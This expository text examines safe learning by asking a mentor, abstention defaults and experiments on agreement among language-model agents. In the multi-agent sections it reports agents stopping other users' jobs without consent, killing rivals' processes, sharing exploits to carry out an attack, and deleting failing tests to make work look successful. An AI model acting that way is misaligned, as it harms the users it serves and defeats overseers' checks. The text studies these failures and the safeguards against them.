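An agent that cannot recognise danger can also ask someone who can. In the model of Plaut and colleagues, a learner sees a situation at each step and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what she would do. The learner tries to maximise the product of its chances of surviving each step, but it never finds out how risky an action was. Its regret is the mentor's chance of surviving the whole run minus its own.

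The learner needs some way to apply the mentor's answers to new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume local generalisation, which means that copying what the mentor did in a similar situation is nearly as safe as doing what she would do now. If $\mu_t(x,a)$ is the chance that action $a$ avoids a catastrophe in situation $x$ at step $t$, and $\pi$ is the mentor's policy, then

$$|\mu_t(x,\pi(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi(x'))| \le L\,\|x-x'\|$$

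for some constant $L$ and any two situations $x$ and $x'$.

Being able to ask a mentor for help is not enough by itself. If the share of steps on which the learner asks shrinks to zero as runs get longer, its worst-case regret tends to 1. This means that in some environments the learner almost certainly causes a catastrophe even though the mentor never does.

To prove this, Plaut and colleagues divide the possible situations into many sections. Each section has its own correct action, which gives no clue about the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps and 1,000 questions, and $L = 1$. The learner has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and guesses wrong about half the time. The risk of catastrophe from a wrong action rises from zero at the edge of a section to 1 in 20,000 in the middle. The learner makes about 450,000 such mistakes, so its chance of surviving the run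 is about 1 in 77,000.

The positive theorem adds the premise that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn where no mistake is final. One example is the class of rules that tell a driver to pull out if the gap in traffic is longer than some fixed number of seconds. The learner can find the right number as long as the gaps it meets are sufficiently varied. (Formally, the class must have a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension with situations that are not too concentrated. Both dimensions measure how many different patterns of decisions the class can produce.)

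The algorithm gives every candidate policy a weight. It queries the mentor at random moments and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with her, which keeps mistakes rare. It also queries her whenever the current situation is too far from every situation in which it has observed her taking its chosen action. Any remaining mistake then happens close to a known case, so it adds little risk. For situations described by $n$ numbers and a run of $T$ steps, the regret is at most of order $T^{-1/(2n+1)}\log T$, and the share of steps with a query also tends to zero as $T$ grows.

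The theorem compares runs of different lengths. A learner with a longer run sets a stricter threshold for familiarity, which lowers its total extra risk, but the chance that a catastrophe has occurred can only rise as any one run continues. The guarantee is also relative to the mentor, so if the mentor has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the learner has about the same chance.

Local generalisation depends on how the learner measures similarity. Two camera images of a junction can differ by only a few pixels even when the light is red in one and green in the other, so a learner that compares pixels would treat them as the same situation and copy the wrong action. Plaut and colleagues require only that a suitable measure exists and that the learner can compute distances with it, but this is equivalent to requiring a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has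 built.

### When actions change what comes next

The first theorem covers only the avoidance of catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to rewards in a world where actions have permanent effects. In its "Heaven or Hell" example, one action leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, and the learner cannot tell which is which. Under some earlier definitions of regret, a learner in Hell counts as successful because no action there is better than any other. The paper's definition compares the learner with a mentor who starts from the same state and may have gone to Heaven.

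If "catastrophe" includes any move to worse states than the mentor would reach, the reward a learner loses over $T$ steps is provably at most $T+1$ times its total extra risk. Since the total extra risk tends to zero as $T$ grows, so does the average reward lost per step. The learner asks for help on a share of steps of order $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$, ignoring other factors. It starts with no knowledge of its environment, and nobody resets it after a mistake.

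Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It takes a lot of computation, must observe the full state, and still needs the perfect detector. It also asks for help too often when situations have many dimensions. Over a million steps, the formula gives a rate of asking of 10 per cent for one car described by its position and speed ($n = 2$), and 72 per cent for ten such cars treated as one learner ($n = 20$).

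### Several learners and a busy mentor

All these theorems cover one learner and one mentor. If the two cars at the junction learned separately, each could find the situation familiar from its solo crossings and not ask for help. Local generalisation could also fail, because whether "go" is safe depends on what the other car does at the same moment, and a car's description of its situation does not include that. Separate mentors could tell both cars to go at once. A single mentor who sees both cars could give them compatible instructions, but she would need to answer both in time.

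The theorems assume that the mentor answers immediately and limit only the total number of questions. Even if agents rarely ask for help, answers can be delayed when one event makes the same situation unfamiliar to all of them at once. In December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across San Francisco. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's driverless taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, treating them as four-way stops, but sometimes asked staff to confirm that it was safe to go. So many cars asked at once that a backlog formed, and the delayed answers added to the congestion. If ten helpers each need 30 seconds per request, the last of 200 simultaneous requests is answered after ten minutes.

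Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about power cuts so that they can decide for themselves more often. This shortens the queue but relies more on the cars' judgement.

Stopping, the cars' default action, also carried risks. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) points out that hundreds of stationary taxis could block emergency vehicles after an earthquake or during a fire. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some of the taxis blocked one another. To clear such a jam, helpers may have to move particular cars first, which is difficult if the system handles each car's request separately.

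### Abstaining in flight

An aircraft in flight cannot stop when its computers lose reliable data, but they can abstain by returning control to the pilots. On 1 June 2009, ice probably blocked the airspeed probes of an Air France Airbus over the Atlantic, and its speed readings became inconsistent. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the flight control system, working as designed, rejected the readings, switched off the autopilot and automatic thrust, and changed to a mode with fewer protections.

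*Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigators BEA, describes what followed. The two co-pilots did not connect the loss of airspeed readings with the correct procedure, and their control inputs destabilised the aircraft. It stalled, losing much of its lift, and the crew never recognised this. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the readings failed, killing all 228 people on board. Abstention was only one step in this chain of events, but it was safe only if the crew could take over immediately, and they did not regain control.

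Consensus sampling counts abstention as free of risk. If abstaining leads to a catastrophe with probability $a$, the bound on the total risk becomes

$$R\varepsilon + (1-Z)^R a,$$

which has the same form as the bound for the variant that always answers. Take $\varepsilon$ as one in a million, $R = 10$ and $a$ as one in 1,000. With $Z = 0.5$, the bound is about 1.1 in 100,000, so abstention hardly matters. With $Z = 0.01$, it is about 91 in 100,000, and nearly all of that comes from abstaining. A designer can then reduce the risk more by improving the default than by choosing safer models.

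An aircraft's default has to be a manoeuvre, such as level flight with a fixed nose angle and engine power, and it is safe only while there is enough fuel and a clear path ahead. Two aircraft at the same height on crossing courses could collide if both followed this default, so a group has to check in advance that its members' defaults are safe together.

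## Experiments on agreement among language-model agents

The convergence theorems for averaging and trimming assume that every honest agent follows a fixed rule. A language-model agent instead reads a description of the situation and writes a reply, which can differ each time even if the description is the same. Researchers therefore need experiments to find out whether groups of such agents reach agreement.

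### Agreeing on a number

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents to agree on a number. Each agent starts with a random whole number from 0 to 50 and has no stake in which number the group chooses. In each round, every agent sends the others a proposal with a short justification, then votes to stop or continue. A run ends when two-thirds of the agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. It counts as valid consensus if all honest agents then hold the same number and at least one of them started with it.

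Berdoz and colleagues tested agents running two small open models from Alibaba, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B. They report 600 runs, although 12 settings with 25 runs each make 300. With no hostile agents, only 41.6 per cent of runs reached valid consensus. The rate was 67.4 per cent for Qwen3-14B and 15.8 per cent for Qwen3-8B, and it fell from 46.6 per cent with 4 agents to 33.3 per cent with 16. The task is easy for ordinary software, since agents that always switched to the lowest proposal would agree after two rounds.

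Most failed runs timed out, and few ended in agreement on a wrong number. Timing out is a failure of liveness, which is harmless in this game but could be fatal for two aircraft waiting to land.

Some prompts included a warning that hostile agents might be present, although there were none. For Qwen3-14B, this warning lowered the success rate from 75.4 to 59.1 per cent and doubled the time to agreement.

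The researchers then added between one and four hostile agents to eight honest ones. Even one hostile agent made the success rate collapse, although the honest agents had more than enough votes to end the run and the hostile agents had to send the same message to every recipient. No protocol could have guaranteed success here, because there were too many possible numbers for so few agents to be sure of choosing an honest agent's number. That limit explains wrong choices, but it does not explain the stalls, which again made up most of the failures.

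### Trimming what the agents see

Anand and Pappas tested whether trimming helps. Their 15 honest agents used Llama-3.2-3B, an even smaller model from Meta, and received only the previous round's proposals. In the trimmed version, an ordinary program was given the number of hostile agents and removed that many of the highest proposals and that many of the lowest before passing the rest to the model. The table shows how often all honest agents ended with the same number. Raising the temperature setting makes a model's replies more random.

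| Temperature | Trimming | No hostile agents | 2 hostile agents | 4 hostile agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | No | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| 0.3 | Yes | Not applicable | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | No | 70% | 10% | 30% |
| 0.5 | Yes | Not applicable | 100% | 100% |
| 0.7 | No | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.7 | Yes | Not applicable | 100% | 90% |

Each figure comes from only ten trials, and even ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The figures without trimming also vary a lot. In another test with two hostile agents, the agents agreed in 40 per cent of trials after 10 rounds, 70 per cent after 20 and 20 per cent after 30. Still, the advantage of trimming is too large and too consistent to be noise.

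With 15 honest agents, the one-third limit allows up to seven hostile ones, so the untrimmed groups failed where a suitable protocol would have succeeded. Trimming continued to work beyond the limit, but only because the attack was weak. The hostile agents had instructions to propose numbers near the top or bottom of the range, which trimming removes, and they did not know about the trimming. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that an adversary could evade it by proposing values inside the honest range.

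Trimming also helped when no agents were hostile. With six proposals removed from each end, the 15 honest agents agreed in all ten trials, versus six without trimming. Each agent then saw only the two or three middle numbers, so the filter had done most of the narrowing before the model replied.

### Agreeing on an answer

Written answers can't be sorted by size as numbers can, so one solution is to give more weight to agents that report higher confidence. But a hostile agent can claim to be certain. Lee and colleagues therefore have each agent score its neighbours' answers itself. The agent discards up to $F$ of the lowest-scoring answers, where $F$ is the assumed number of unreliable neighbours, but keeps any that score at least as high as its own. It then revises its answer using the rest.

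One experiment tested this method on competition mathematics with a frontier model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol. Four honest agents worked alongside three hostile ones that gave poor answers and claimed full confidence. After six rounds, the majority of honest agents was right on 93.3 per cent of problems, compared with 10 per cent under a method that relied on self-reported confidence.

However, all four honest agents had solved every problem before they exchanged any messages. A majority vote at that point would have been right every time, so even the better method made the group slightly less accurate. The method was more useful in groups with weaker members. On another mathematics test, the accuracy of the weaker honest agents rose from about 43 per cent to between 55 and 60 per cent, and the stronger ones improved a little.

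The method depends on agents recognising a good answer. Lee and colleagues point out that an overconfident agent may discard correct answers and keep its own mistake. They tested only one kind of attack, on questions with a known correct answer. With seven agents and six rounds, the method takes 91 model calls per question.

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo, 2025) separates the agents that write answers from those that judge them. In earlier designs, the group votes on one leader's proposal at a time, so a series of hostile leaders can delay a decision for a long time. In Jo's design, all the workers answer at once, and evaluators score every answer on five criteria. The system combines each answer's scores using a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the score vectors, which a minority of false scores can shift only by a limited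 amount. It then selects the answer with the highest combined score.

This design got 71 of 100 exam questions right, compared with 64 and 50 for two forms of voting on a leader's proposal. However, Jo did not run the voting methods. He assumed they would select an answer about a third or halfway down the evaluators' ranking, which for nine workers means the fourth or fifth best. The comparison therefore shows only that the evaluators' top choice was right more often than the answers they ranked fourth or fifth.

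The evidence on hostile evaluators comes from a single question. Eight honest evaluators chose a correct answer when there were up to six hostile evaluators. With seven, a hostile worker's answer won, even though honest evaluators were still the majority. A decision took about 221 seconds, which is acceptable for answering an exam question but too slow for coordinating cars as they approach a junction.

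### Frontier models that serve different people

More capable models do not remove the difficulty when agents serve different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in 77 scenarios where several users share a scarce resource. It compared a team of agents, one for each user and able to message each other, with a single agent serving everyone.

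The table gives results for two Anthropic models. In the first two tasks, the percentages are shares of the best achievable value. In the clinic, they are the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient losing theirs.

| Task | Opus 5: one agent | Opus 5: team | Sonnet 5: one agent | Sonnet 5: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers share a budget for AI use | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
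| Programmers share a queue before a deadline | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Urgent patients need places in a full clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

As in the number game, larger groups tended to stall. In the budget task, the share of GPT-5.6-sol agents that took any action fell from 82 per cent in teams of four to 25 per cent in teams of 16, though the scenarios also differed between team sizes. Agents from OpenAI and Alibaba stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so a test that measured only the group's total score would have rewarded it.

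The clinic task is the closest of these to a safety problem, because an urgent patient who misses the deadline may come to harm. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, Opus 5 teams missed some patients even though the information was available. In 80 per cent of these cases, at least one agent knew all the relevant facts by the end, but nobody had booked the appointment. The teams did better without direct messages (81 per cent) than with them (69.5 per cent), though agents without direct messages could still read shared notes.

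Clear rules helped more than discussion. Paliskara and colleagues told every agent to book urgent patients the same day, to act on information from relatives and to finish the booking before ending the call. This raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, well above that of the single agent, which did not have these instructions. In the budget task, telling a team leader to rank jobs by value raised the performance of groups of four and eight above that of the single agent. But these tests had no hostile agents, and a group that follows one leader depends on that leader being reliable.

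Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the company's own tests. Agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, but have trouble when they must deal with each other as peers with separate goals and no clear hierarchy. Machine's *Anthropic agents launch "turf wars" and get locked into "conflict loops"* (2026) describes an experiment in which several agents were each told to rewrite the same program in a different language, without knowing about the others. Within four hours of noticing one another, they concluded that their rivals were sabotaging them and began killing each other's processes. Because the orders were incompatible, any agreement would have required at least one agent to disobey, but the agents did not have to attack one another.

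Another of Anthropic's experiments divided the key facts among the agents. In *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？*, a Chinese account of the research, 冷眸 (2026) reports that groups chose the best option at most about 85 per cent of the time, less often than a single agent with all the facts. More sceptical agents suppressed correct dissent, while more open ones were easier to manipulate. The warning about traitors in the number game had a similar drawback.

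### A thousand agents and one proof

Very large teams can succeed if something other than discussion keeps them consistent. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which 1,000 agents, one leading and 999 helping, wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. They had a list of 60 statements to prove and some material from an earlier proof, and no human directed them during the run.

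The agents claimed tasks and shared notes in a database, so they did not have to agree by talking. The database's transactions kept simultaneous entries consistent, so it served much of the purpose of a consensus protocol. A program checked every proof that the agents submitted, a form of external validity that prevented the group from adopting a false step however many agents believed it. In earlier attempts at the proof, agents had lost track of the project and stopped collaborating effectively.

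The experiment also limited the harm a mistake could do. Each agent worked in an isolated environment without internet access, and a classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran. A failed proof only wastes time, so the result does not show that a similar team could safely run a power network, where there may be no exact way to check a decision and no chance to try again.

Successful coordination can be dangerous. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents under test shared exploits on a message board and carried out an attack that might otherwise have failed.

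### Sharing a resource that can collapse

None of the number games has a catastrophic option. Every number is as good as any other, and a group that fails can start again. GovSim, a 2024 simulation, comes closer to including such an option. Its agents share a renewable resource, such as the fish in a lake, for up to 12 rounds. According to *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the agents decide simultaneously how much to take, then discuss the result before the next round.

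*Theory of Scene* (2026) gives the arithmetic for a lake that holds up to 100 units of fish. Whatever remains after each round's catch doubles, up to that limit, and the stock collapses if it falls below 5. Five agents can therefore take 10 units each from a full lake indefinitely. If each takes 11, the stock at the start of each round falls from 100 to 90, then 70, then 30, and the fourth catch empties the lake. Until then, the agents can still save the stock if they agree to take less.

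*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports that only a small fraction of models in the original study sustained the resource, and that the others failed mostly because they did not reason about the long-term effects of their catches. Those models are now old, but smaller recent ones have a similar problem. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had four copies of one model draw electricity from a shared reserve, each instructed to maintain its own supply. They used GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3.

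All three models preserved the reserve as long as demand did not exceed its maximum refill rate. When demand was 20 per cent above that rate, they overdrew the reserve. Between the fifth and seventh rounds it fell below the level at which it refills fastest, which reduced their own later supply. The researchers calculated that even purely self-interested users would have sustained the reserve if they gave reasonable weight to the future. The result therefore looks more like impatience than selfishness. The agents could not communicate, so the experiment does not show whether discussion would have helped.

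In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) gave agents a stronger way to agree. Five agents share a lake, and each needs seven units a round. An agent that falls short and has no savings left is permanently eliminated. After each catch, the agents can propose laws written as short programs, such as a limit on catches. The system tests each law on a copy of the lake, shows the agents a preview, and enforces the law if a majority votes for it.

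When fish were plentiful, the group lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving in 21 of 40 runs without laws (52.5 per cent) and 30 of 40 runs with them (75 per cent). After correction for the study's six comparisons, chance could explain this difference ($p = 0.21$). When the lake could no longer feed everyone, the success rate was zero without laws and 2.5 per cent with them, which was not a significant difference either.

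In this harshest setting, the lake eventually yields 28 units a round, enough for four agents but not five. The group can survive by removing a member early, and the agents often drafted laws to do so but almost always voted them down. Across all settings, laws whose preview named the agent to be removed made up 17 per cent of proposals, but only 1.6 per cent of these laws passed. Rejecting such a law was not a safe default, because the stock kept shrinking while the agents voted.

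The form of the preview strongly affected the vote. Rehm had agents vote repeatedly on slightly different versions of one law. It passed 8 per cent of the time when the removal was immediate and the preview named the victim, and 55 per cent when the removal would happen only in a later crisis and the preview showed no effect. A gap remained even when the voters saw the full program and most of them described the removal in their own words. A preview that covers only the next step can miss later harm, as can a controller that plans only a short way ahead.

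Replacing the vote with a single ruler, whose laws took effect without a majority, raised survival only to 15 per cent. A starting reserve of 100 units raised it to 27.5 per cent, and all five agents survived in ten of the 11 successful runs. The group's shortfall was at most seven units a round, or 84 over the whole run, so the reserve could cover it if the agents agreed to share. Most of the surviving groups therefore did not have to decide on removing members, a decision they were bad at making. Extended reasoning before each decision also raised survival to 27.5 per cent, but every surviving group had removed members.

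### Constraints that weaken as agents pass them on

A group can also agree on a safe rule and later stop following it. Suppose a team of coding agents accepts the rule "delete nothing outside the login folder". One agent summarises the plan for another as "clean up irrelevant files", and the second agent deletes something important. Both may believe they are following the plan. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, call this constraint drift, in which a safety rule loses its force as agents summarise, delegate and act.

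They distinguish five forms. A rule may drop out of an agent's memory, or permission to read files may turn into permission to change them. Secret information may leak through internal messages, and records may be too poor to show why the system allowed an action. Finally, agents may weaken a rule to make the task look more successful, for example by deleting a test that their program fails.

Their remedy is to store each rule outside the agents as a signed record with a scope and an expiry date. Before any critical action, a program checks the action against the current records and blocks it if it would break a rule. This works like a shield, and its guarantee similarly requires that every critical action pass through the check and that the check correctly predict what the action will do. Li and colleagues accept that some instructions, such as "be careful with this data", are too vague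 for this check and need human judgement.

As evidence, they replayed 4,979 recorded runs from a test of privacy leaks. Filtering only the final answers reduced leaks in those answers from 27.2 to 2.9 per cent of runs, but secrets still leaked through internal messages or shared memory in 68.8 per cent. Applying a simple version of their check to every message and memory entry cut internal leaks to 4.6 per cent.

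This is good evidence that checking only a group's final output misses most violations. It is weaker evidence for drift, because the replay counts leaks in each channel but does not track where a rule weakens as it passes from one agent to the next. The recorded agents also could not react to the check, whereas live agents might rephrase a blocked message or find another route. A rate of 4.6 per cent would be far too high if a single violation were a catastrophe.
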